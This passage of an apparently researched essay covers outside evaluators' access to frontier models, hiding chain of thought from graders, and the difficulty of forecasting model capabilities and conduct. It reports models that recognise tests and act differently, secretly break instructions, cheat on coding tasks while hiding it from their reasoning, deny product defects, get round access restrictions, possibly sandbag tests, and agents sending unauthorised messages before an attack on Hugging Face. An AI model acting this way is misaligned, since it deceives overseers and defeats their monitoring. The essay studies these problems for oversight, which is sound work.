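Defenders of secrecy can reply that the public doesn't need to see everything if trustworthy inspectors can. Cofone himself recommends graded disclosure, with totals for the public, detailed studies for regulators and code for auditors who sign confidentiality agreements. The Minnesota court similarly ordered UnitedHealth to give particular documents to particular people.

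Confidentiality can also protect an evaluator's work. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot by AVERI, an AI auditing institute, in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts and so could not prepare its model for them.

Inspectors' findings depend on how much access they have to a model. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that sending a model questions and reading its answers is no longer enough, because some models notice when they are being tested and behave better. Apollo, which tests AI systems for deception, had studied this with OpenAI by editing the written reasoning of the model o3. When the researchers removed passages in which the model recognised a test, the share of cases where it secretly broke its instructions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the share fell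 from 24.5% to 18.6%. An outsider who could only exchange messages with the model could not have run this experiment.

Apollo Research wants evaluators to have the raw chain of thought, the model's internal states, permission to train it further, and versions with fewer safeguards. It also wants them to have whatever access the company's own testers have, unless the company can show that evaluators don't need it. Evaluators could do the most sensitive work in isolated facilities, so the company would not have to release its weights. Most of the safety arguments for secrecy don't apply to this kind of white-box access, though each additional person with access could leak information.

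In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic promised to host independent evaluators with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published that month, recommended that such assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear route for raising concerns. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, an interpretability company, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The newsletter thezvi collected the terms the parties had published.

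| Assessor | Subject | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI chooses which staff they can interview and may ask for redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Narrower than METR's own proposal; a second study, of monitoring, awaits agreement |
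| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and their raw chains of thought | No published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Training runs, using interpretability tools | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Some of these terms protect the assessors' independence. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs and facilities, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not simply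 because it is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how any redactions affect its conclusions.

The access still falls well short of what Altman promised, and Transluce says its own is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

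These restrictions matter because an assessor can only ask for records that it knows exist. One team at OpenAI had seen the agents' unauthorised messages in May, weeks before the attack. An outside assessor with access only to an agreed set of models and datasets could easily have missed those messages and, not knowing to ask for them, would have had no refused request to report. It might have learned of them if it had been free to talk to that team or read what the team wrote to colleagues.

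OpenAI told the American broadcaster NPR, whose report Boise State Public Radio carried, that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. That is a fair defence of a first attempt, and Transluce already plans a longer study with broader access in early 2027. Critics want more than gradually broader access. In *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The newsletter thezvi says that three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also think the terms make it easy to hide things, and that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

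OpenAI agreed to all this voluntarily, under some political pressure, and it decides whether to grant each further request. A court can compel disclosure, but usually only after the harm has occurred. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in November over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control", citing 80 incidents. The patients who sued UnitedHealth waited years for their documents.

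## Withholding information from the model and from its training

Developers also withhold information from their models and from the programs that train them. They keep test questions out of the training data, and some stop the programs that score a model from reading its chain of thought. They do this to learn more about the model, just as a teacher keeps an exam paper secret because she would learn less about her pupils if they had seen it.

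A signal stops being independent evidence once training rewards it. A high score on a surprise test is good evidence of skill because little else would produce it. If training rewards that score, the model may reach it by memorising answers or exploiting a weakness in the test. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target.

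### Tests the model has not seen

Suppose a model can answer 60% of unfamiliar questions, and its developer tests it on 1,000 questions, 300 of which were in the training data with their answers. If the model has memorised those 300, it will also get about 420 of the other 700 right and score about 72%. Using that score to forecast how it will do on new questions would overestimate its performance by about 12 points. Developers can search the training data for copies of test questions and remove them, but a search for exact copies won't find reworded or translated questions.

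A test can lose some of its value even if the model never trains on it, because the developer may use it to choose between versions of the model. Suppose the developer trains 20 versions, each with a true accuracy of 60%, and releases the one that scores highest on 1,000 fresh questions. Chance typically shifts each score by about 1.5 points. If these shifts are independent, the highest score will be about 63% on average. To get an accurate figure, the developer has to retest the chosen version on questions that weren't used to choose it.

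Tests of conduct have the same weakness. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, warns that developers can easily put training pressure on something they meant to hold out. It gives the example of honeypots, tests that seem to offer a model a chance to misbehave. A model trained on honeypots, or on examples that resemble them, may get better at recognising tests instead of behaving better. Good results on honeypots would then be weak evidence of how it behaves in real use.

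Outsiders can't repeat a secret test, so a developer could choose easy questions or mark them generously without anyone else knowing. In April 2026, OpenAI published data and code from its tests of monitorability, which is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning, actions or internals. Some of the tests rely on private or restricted data, so other researchers can't run the full set. Publishing a test also has a drawback, because anything on the internet may end up in the training data of later models.

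Confidential access for outsiders reduces this problem, although the public still has to trust the results they report. According to thezvi, OpenAI's outside assessors can receive evaluation data where their work requires it. Evaluators can also write their own secret tests, as in AVERI's pilot with Google.

A capable model may also work out what its developer withheld. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that newer models are better at noticing invented data, or obstacles that seem designed to test a particular behaviour. This awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, as in Apollo's experiment with o3. It seriously limits secrecy, because a model that hasn't seen the questions beforehand can still recognise that it is being tested. However, in a recent OpenAI study, models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was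 still useful for comparing models even though it could misstate how often each would misbehave.

### Keeping the chain of thought from graders

Reinforcement learning uses a program called a grader, often itself a language model, to score the model being trained. If the grader sees only the model's actions and final answer, training pushes the model to make those look good. Training also changes the reasoning, but mainly by favouring reasoning that leads to high-scoring answers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the reasoning may therefore contain information, such as an intention to misbehave, that training teaches the model to keep out of its answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that, in almost every setting examined, reading the chain of thought revealed substantially more than watching actions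 and answers alone.

If the grader also reads the reasoning, the model can raise its score either by behaving better or by writing reasoning that looks better, so training encourages both.

The numbers in this example are invented. A model goes wrong in 100 of 1,000 training episodes, and its reasoning shows the fault in 90 of those 100. The developer then has a grader penalise every fault that the reasoning shows. This removes 95% of those 90 faults and none of the other 10.

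| | Before the penalties | After the penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that show in the reasoning | 90 | 4.5 |
| Faults that do not show | 10 | 10 |
| All faults | 100 | 14.5 |
| Share of faults that show | 90% | 31% |

The model does behave better, but a developer who relies on the reasoning will overestimate the improvement. If she still assumes that the reasoning reveals 90% of faults, she will see 4.5 and estimate a total of 5, when the real total is 14.5.

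The table also assumes that any episode that stops looking wrong has stopped going wrong. If 20 of the 85.5 episodes that no longer look wrong still go wrong, there are 34.5 faults, and the reasoning reveals only 13% of them. *CoT Monitoring* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments that penalising what a model's reasoning reveals can leave misbehaviour in place while making it harder to see.

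OpenAI has made it a stated practice to hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports this as one of the early guidelines on reinforcement learning that OpenAI published in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in September 2026, two months after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes safety cases as an aspiration it is building towards, but it thinks developers should have to document safety before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

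### Graders that saw the reasoning by accident

Developers have broken this rule without meaning to. Redwood Research collected three cases from Anthropic's own disclosures. Graders saw the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, apparently because Anthropic had not settled whether it wanted to prevent this. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported a technical error that exposed reasoning in under 0.01% of episodes, most of them near the end of training. Anthropic later disclosed, in a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, that a separate error had exposed reasoning in about 8% of that model's training episodes. That error had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and it went unnoticed for a long time.

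Redwood Research thinks someone could have found the larger error by inspecting 100 random samples of what the graders received. If 8% of the samples were faulty, the chance of drawing 100 good ones would be 0.92^100, or about one in 4,000. The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of catching the smaller error. For rare errors, Redwood Research suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in an episode and checks whether the score changes. Redwood Research guesses that one person could have built a reasonably dependable process in a couple of weeks.

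These mistakes probably did little direct harm. The models were not very dangerous, and Anthropic's argument that they were safe did not rely much on their reasoning. But the company had meant to hide the reasoning from graders, and for several models it failed to notice that graders could see it. Redwood Research reasonably worries that similar mistakes will matter more when models are more capable and AI systems do more of the development work.

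OpenAI found its own case by building a program to detect such errors and running it over past training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses what the company published about it. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, graders with access to the reasoning had scored 1.5% of training episodes. OpenAI concluded that this was unlikely to have had a substantial effect. The graders gave similar scores whether or not they saw the reasoning, and the model's results in monitorability tests stayed fairly constant during the affected part of training.

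Redwood Research mostly agreed. It wrote that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the affected models. Its remaining concern was about effects too rare for OpenAI's measurements to detect. Suppose the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowered its score only then. The penalty would apply to 1.5% × 0.1% of all episodes, or 15 in a million. (Redwood Research's figure is ten times higher because of an arithmetic error.) The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal, and its test results would hardly change. Redwood Research put the chance that the exposure had suppressed something like this at perhaps 3%.

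Whether 15 affected episodes per million can teach a model anything depends on the total number of episodes. OpenAI treats the scale of its reinforcement learning as commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't work out how many episodes were affected. The company reported experiments in which it deliberately graded reasoning, all but one of which involved more affected episodes than any released model. Redwood Research found the evidence compelling for the kinds of reasoning OpenAI examined. It would like OpenAI to repeat the experiments for rare remarks about dangerous goals, because training may change these at a different speed.

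### What happens to faults that show

A developer who withholds a model's reasoning from graders may read a plan to cheat in that reasoning and have no penalty to apply. In the invented example, she accepts 100 faults when she could have had 14.5. Some mistakes are also hard to see outside the reasoning, such as an invalid argument that happens to reach the right answer to a maths problem.

How much she loses depends on what else she can do with the evidence. If her staff can stop every fault that shows in the reasoning, 10 faults per 1,000 episodes will get past them with or without the penalties, though the penalties save them work. In the worse version, where 20 faults continue but no longer show, the number they miss rises from 10 to 30.

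She can also use the reasoning to find out why the model cheats. If a coding task accepts programs that don't work, she can repair the task so that the model is no longer rewarded for cheating, whether or not its reasoning mentions it. Suppose that repairs like this remove 80% of all faults, visible or not, leaving 20, of which the reasoning still reveals 18. That seems better than 14.5 faults of which she can see 4.5, unless the faults are so harmful that having fewer matters more than being able to find them.

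OpenAI's guidelines follow this approach. According to The Indian Express, they recommend that people and AI agents check training data for flaws, and that developers adjust graders to penalise attempts to cheat. Without access to the model's reasoning, such graders have to rely on its actions.

This doesn't make the reasoning fully independent of training. OpenAI also tracks signs of misalignment during reinforcement learning and uses them when deciding whether to continue or modify a run. If a developer keeps changing a run until the reasoning looks good, she is selecting for good-looking reasoning, much as she would by releasing the best of 20 versions. But she makes only a few such decisions, while graders score an enormous number of episodes.

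### Pressure on answers that reaches the reasoning

Hiding the reasoning from graders only partly protects it. The same network produces both the reasoning and the answer, so training that changes how a model answers can also change how it reasons. One possible mechanism, which OpenAI described in 2025, is that a model may more easily reach high-scoring answers if it avoids lines of reasoning that sometimes lead to low-scoring answers.

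In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) studied what happens when a reward that depends only on the output favours the wrong thing. They trained pairs of models on the same tasks, rewarding one model in each pair for doing what the prompt asked and the other for doing something else. In one task, the prompt set a word limit but the reward went to answers that exceeded it. In another, the model compared two responses that people liked equally and was rewarded for choosing the one from Google's Gemini.

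The models with the faulty rewards did the wrong thing 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for the other models. A separate model that read their reasoning detected only 18% of these cases. In the word-limit task, the reasoning was mainly about staying within the limit, but the answers could be three times too long.

This shows that a faulty reward can produce misbehaviour that doesn't appear in the reasoning, even when no grader reads the reasoning. It is weaker evidence that pressure on answers removes reports a model would otherwise have made. A model can write too much out of habit, without planning to, so it might not have reported this even without that pressure. A long, complicated deception would probably need more planning, and more of that planning might appear in the reasoning.

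Evidence from large training runs is mixed. OpenAI followed two of its frontier runs in 2025 and found that monitorability rose at first and did not fall materially afterwards, but it warned that these were only two cases and that larger runs might differ. In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase a model's control over its reasoning text. The GPT-6 Astra system card, as quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, reports lower monitorability than in earlier models. OpenAI now evaluates monitorability during training and before release, which is sensible if a ban on grading the reasoning text can't guarantee that the text stays informative.

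Redwood Research thinks that pressure on answers could easily matter more than the small accidents at OpenAI, and that training on text from earlier models could too, since that text may pass on reasoning that is already uninformative. Redwood also guesses that Anthropic's models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and that such accidents are not the main cause. Anthropic's models sometimes do their thinking in the answer itself, where graders are supposed to look, and don't sharply distinguish thinking from answering. If Redwood is right, a developer could follow the rule perfectly and still train its models to reveal less.

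Yan and Hewitt's remedy gives the model more information. They showed another language model a selection of outputs with their scores, had it guess what the reward favoured, and put that guess into the prompts during training. The trained models then often mentioned what the reward actually favoured in their reasoning. Monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. The method did not require anyone to know in advance what was wrong with the reward. However, it tells the model about a flaw that the developer would prefer to fix, so it is most useful for flaws the developer hasn't yet found.

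### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) go further and reward the reasoning itself. They reward it for being informative about the output, rather than for looking innocent, so that a reader can better predict what the model will do.

For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an answer. Leaving aside an adjustment for the length of the answer, the reward for a chain of thought is

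reward = log(*p* / *m*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives to the answer after the reasoning that preceded it, and *m* is the average probability of the same answer after each of the sampled chains. Suppose there are four chains, and the answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after each of the other three. Then *m* is 0.35 and the reward is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the answer is equally likely after all four chains, the reward is log 1, or zero. So when a model cheats, reasoning that makes the cheating predictable gets a higher reward than bland reasoning that could have preceded any answer.

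A model could in theory earn this reward with a private code that predicts its answers but means nothing to a human reader. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues penalise the model for changing which answers follow from a given piece of reasoning. They also concentrate training on the least informative reasoning, so that the model can't raise its average by improving chains that were already clear. The method doesn't judge whether the reasoning sounds good or bad, so the model has no particular judge to exploit. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) rewards monitorability through a judge that reads the reasoning, which is a riskier approach.

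Anwar and colleagues tried their method on three models whose reasoning had become less informative through earlier training. In one, which had learned to keep its reasoning short, the new training recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on difficult science questions but only 24% on contest mathematics, and kept most of the reduction in length. This is less recovery than the phrase "most or all" in their summary suggests.

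The results for the other two models were more striking. One, a coding model, cheated in 86% of its answers before the training, and a reader of its reasoning would have caught 1.4% of the cheating. After the training, it cheated in 27% of its answers, and a reader would have caught 37% of the cheating. Undetected cheating fell from about 850 to about 170 of every 1,000 answers. The third model answered customers' questions and often denied that products had defects. These denials fell from 56% to 25% of the relevant cases, and the share that a reader of the reasoning could detect rose from 40% to 93%.

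The customer-service model's reasoning became less informative after it was trained on invented documents about monitoring, even though no grader had penalised what it wrote. Developers who want to rely on a model's reasoning may therefore have to watch for training data that describes how people check that reasoning.

Much of the improvement came from changes in behaviour. The coding model cheated less, mainly because it moved towards reasoning that led to correct programs, and its remaining cheating was easier to detect. The reduction in cheating is welcome, but because the method changes behaviour as well as making it more visible, a developer would have to check that the other changes were harmless. The training also made some models' reasoning considerably longer, which makes them more expensive to run.

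Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that they worked with models in controlled conditions. They don't know whether the method would help with stronger agents whose reasoning had become uninformative on its own, or whether its benefits would last through further training. Goodhart's law also applies to their reward. Once training rewards a model for a high log(*p* / *m*), a high value is no longer good evidence that people can follow the reasoning. They therefore measured the results with separate tests, and a developer who adopted the method would also have to keep such tests out of training.

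## Whether more capable systems are harder to forecast

Developers keep test questions out of training so that a model's scores will forecast how it does later. Pachocki thinks it gets harder to know what models can do as they become more capable, and he repeated this to reporters when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). Yampolskiy's proof concerns exact prediction of systems smarter than any person, so it doesn't show that Pachocki is right about existing models. People have made forecasts about existing models and later found out whether they were right. Their accuracy depended on whether they were forecasting average error, task scores, single answers or behaviour after release.

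### Average error on text

A language model's average error in predicting text is the easiest of these to forecast. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a scaling law to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average of −log *p* over many word pieces, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of word pieces in the training text. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the text grows. E is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and text, because even a perfect predictor can't always tell which word comes next. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

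For a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion word pieces, the formula gives an error of about 1.94. Using ten times as many weights and ten times as much text would take about 100 times as much computing and lower the error to 1.81. That drop means the typical probability the model gives the correct next word piece would rise from about 14% to about 16%.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's final error made with a simpler formula, *aC*^*b* + *c*, where *C* is the amount of computing used in training and *c* is the error that remains however much computing is used. OpenAI fitted the formula to small models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing. It made the forecast soon after GPT-4's training began, without using the early results. GPT-4's final error, measured on computer code that it had not trained on, was very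 close to the forecast.

Greater capability has not made this kind of prediction fail. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI found that Hoffmann's published constants fitted the original data poorly, but they corrected the constants without changing the form of the equation. A more important limit is that these laws describe the first stage of training, and developers now get much of a model's ability from reinforcement learning. Devvrit Khatri and colleagues reported in 2025 that they could forecast the later part of a large reinforcement learning run by fitting an S-shaped curve to its early part. This is encouraging, though they forecast performance on problems like the ones in training.

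Forecasting how many referral letters a hospital's model will sort correctly also requires knowing how a fall from 1.94 to 1.81 affects performance on that task.

### Scores on tasks

Jason Wei and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that developers often can't predict which abilities a larger model will have. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' results. In three-digit addition, for instance, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and the score rose sharply only at 13 billion parameters. If dangerous abilities emerge this way, a developer could test every smaller model, find none of them, and still be surprised by the next model.

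Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has ten independent steps and a model completes each with probability *p*. It then completes the whole task with probability *p*^10.

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
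| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

The model improves a great deal between the first two rows, but a researcher who marks only whole tasks sees very little of it. At 0.50, a test of 100 tasks would usually record no successes. The rise from 0.80 to 0.95 then looks like a sudden leap. Someone who had measured the separate steps would have seen steady progress and could have calculated the leap in advance.

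Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for one large collection of tasks appeared under just two marking schemes, neither of which gave credit for a nearly correct answer. GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly when they marked each answer by how far it was from the correct one. They also produced artificial "emergence" in image networks by marking them more strictly.

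This explains a lot of the surprise, but it doesn't make the whole task easy to forecast. People usually care about the whole task, because a program with one broken step may be useless. Small errors in estimating *p* lead to large errors in the predicted score. A forecaster who expects 0.95 will predict a score of 60%, but the score will be 54% if *p* turns out to be 0.94 and 66% if it is 0.96. The calculation also requires knowing the steps, which is hard for an ability nobody has seen yet.

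Later research has not fully supported either side. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that on some tasks, models do no better than guessing until their average error falls below a threshold, even under marking schemes that give partial credit. Schaeffer and other colleagues showed the same year why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast. A model's score depends on the probability it gives to the listed wrong answers as well as to the right one, and these probabilities don't always move together as models grow.

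Charlie Snell and colleagues had more success by giving small models some extra training on the task, which made the ability appear earlier. In some cases they could then predict whether it would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing. This range is useful but far smaller than the ten-thousandfold gap across which OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average error. In 2025, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reanalysed published results and found that task scores followed a simple scaling trend in only 39% of cases.

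Forecasts of GPT-4's performance had mixed success. OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of the computing to predict how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems. The predictions were quite accurate overall but too high for the easiest group. Another task was to judge whether a bet had been sensible, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse on this task as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

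### Forecasts of when a score will arrive

Forecasters often try to predict what the best model's score will be by a certain date. This is harder than predicting a particular model's score from its training, because they also have to guess how much companies will spend, what methods researchers will invent and what companies will release. A bad forecast of this kind therefore doesn't show that a particular model's score was unpredictable from its training.

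Forecasts have nonetheless been poor. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and people with an outstanding record in forecasting to predict how AI systems would perform on several tests of mathematics and general knowledge. On average, the experts gave the actual results a probability of about 25%, and the skilled forecasters gave them about 10%. One question was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Systems reached that standard in July 2025. The experts had given this about a 9% chance of happening by then, and the skilled forecasters about 2%.

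The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did no better with a test it had built itself. It spent five months on Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, had failed every time, but GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had succeeded in every run it finished. According to the Romanian site CursDeGuvernare, in *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, AISI kept raising its forecasts of hacking ability throughout the year, but the models still exceeded them.

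The number of steps in a break-in may partly explain the change from no successes to only successes within two months, which looks like emergence. If a break-in took 50 independent steps, a model with a 90% chance on each would succeed about once in 200 attempts, while one with a 99.9% chance would succeed 95% of the time. This is a rough picture, since a real intruder can retry a failed step, but it suggests that AISI would have learned more from how far GPT-5.6 Sol got than from the fact that it failed.

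These forecasters all expected too little. Forecasters can correct a consistent error like this by expecting more, but AISI tried that and still expected too little. AISI also thinks the models can probably do more than its tests revealed, so its figures may understate their abilities. On the other hand, the simulated network had automatic defences but no security staff watching it, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The result therefore predicts success in a real attack only to the extent that those conditions hold.

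### Single answers

As a model's average score rises, a forecast that it will answer any given question correctly becomes more reliable, but predicting which answers will be wrong may become harder.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Lexin Zhou and colleagues compared older and newer models from three families, including GPT and Llama, on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and tasks that involved rearranging information. The models made more mistakes on questions that people found harder, but Zhou and colleagues found no level of difficulty at which users could rely completely on the larger models. The newer models declined to answer less often, and they gave wrong answers to many of the questions that earlier models had avoided. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones as correct.

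Suppose an old model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and all its mistakes are among the 250 hardest. Staff who check those 250 answers will catch every mistake. A new model answers 950 correctly, but its 50 mistakes are equally likely to fall on any question. Checking the 250 hardest will catch about 12 of them and miss about 38. More mistakes get past the staff than before, even though the new model is more accurate and its average answer is easier to forecast.

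Those models are now old, and in 2025 a larger group that included Zhou and several of the same researchers published a partial remedy, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. It describes 18 scales for what a question demands, such as how much logical reasoning it takes or how specialised the knowledge is. A language model rates each question on every scale. The researchers measure how each AI system's success rate falls as each demand rises, and train a small separate program to predict from the 18 ratings whether the system will answer a new question correctly.

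Microsoft Research, where some of the team worked, reports that these predictions were about 88% accurate on unfamiliar tasks for GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1 model. How good that is depends on how often the system answers correctly. If it answers 75% of the questions correctly, always predicting success will be right 75% of the time, and a predictor with 88% accuracy will make about half as many errors. If the system answers 88% correctly, that predictor is no more accurate than always predicting success, though its estimates may still help staff decide which answers to check. The predictions were less reliable when the new questions came from a test quite unlike those the program had learned from.

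Still, this is good evidence that single answers are at least partly predictable. Much of what alarmed Zhou and colleagues in 2024 came from judging difficulty on one scale, when a question that is easy for people in one respect may be demanding in another. It is less clear how far the method extends to agents, since rewriting a payment system, for example, involves thousands of decisions and has no single correct answer to check.

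### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes it harder to forecast behaviour after release from tests.

*'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests and told researchers it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening. In March 2026, OpenAI traced the same tendency through part of the training of its model o3. The model wrote that it was in an alignment test in 2% of such tests at the start and 20.6% by the end, although this part of training included no alignment tests.

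OpenAI prefers to study a broader behavior that it calls metagaming. In a board game or role-playing game, a player metagames by using knowledge from outside the story to choose a move. A model metagames when it reasons about who might be grading or monitoring it instead of about its task. It can do this without deciding whether it is being tested, and it may be wrong about what the grader rewards. Metagaming became more common during o3's training even where the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning alone does not explain the increase. OpenAI suspects that metagaming generally helps models get high scores, in which case heavy reinforcement learning will tend to produce it.

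Later models appear to continue the trend. The news site Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol metagamed more in its written reasoning than GPT-5.5. It also reports, citing Apollo, that GPT-6 Astra showed evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting. In a passage quoted by thezvi, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

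The percentages come from different tests and counting methods, so they can't be combined into a single curve. But OpenAI's comparisons of successive models all show a change in the same direction. These comparisons cover only what models write down, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. thezvi concludes that without a change of course, future Astra models will always be aware of tests. That goes further than the evidence, though it would be rash for a developer to plan on future models being unaware of tests.

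Evaluation awareness makes low scores ambiguous too. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's tests of biological knowledge, while the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model recognized that OpenAI was testing it and held back, but the model may also have been no better at those tasks. A forecaster who doesn't know which explanation is true can't tell what the model would do for someone who really wanted its help.

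OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that reasoned a great deal about being tested and then met a warning not to go further. They respected such warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. In this case, at least, the tests made the models look less safe than they were, whereas most people would expect a model to behave better when it notices a test. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the difference depends partly on what the model thinks the test is for. For example, a model that takes a blocked folder for a puzzle might try to get round the block because it expects credit for solving it.

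Forecasters can't correct for test error with a fixed safety margin when the error can go in either direction and depends on what the model infers about the tester's purpose. A fixed margin could work if tests always made a model look better than it is by roughly the same amount.

Rankings held up better than rates in OpenAI's study. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models working on an office task meet a restriction, such as an access-denied message. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round it in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. If the ranking carries over to real use, Astra will respect restrictions more often than Sol, but 19% is not a reliable estimate of how often Astra will ignore them. Most of the test situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran them without its production safeguards.

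Real use also produces situations that testers didn't think to include. In July 2026, OpenAI described pausing internal use of a model built for long tasks after a series of incidents. It turned the failures into new tests, and found that training that improved the model's results on these tests also made it safer in production. So tests based on real failures can forecast conduct quite well, but testers can write them only after someone has observed those failures.

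### Forecasts from real conversations

OpenAI's researchers have tried to avoid artificial tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and cut each conversation off after a message from the user. The new model then wrote the next reply. An automatic grader counted how often the new model misbehaved in each of 20 ways, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about the tools it had used, and the researchers used these counts as their forecast. After release, they applied the same grader to real conversations with the new model.

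Because the conversations are real, they rarely look like tests. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether its own transcripts came from a test, and separately checked its reasoning for metagaming:

| Source of the conversation | Judged to be a test | Metagaming in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Simulated release | 5.12% | 0.08% |
| Tests for secret disobedience | 99.99% | 61.87% |
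| Tests for cheating | 100% | 76.03% |
| A mathematics contest | 99.93% | 1.46% |

Williams and colleagues registered three predictions about GPT-5.4 and fixed their forecasts before they looked at its record in production. They predicted that simulation would beat the simple forecast that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as with the previous model. Simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories but was no better overall. They also predicted that simulation would beat forecasts based on OpenAI's usual difficult prompts, and it did, though the difference only narrowly met the usual standard for statistical significance. Their third prediction was that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in more than about three in 100,000 replies, and their audit found none.

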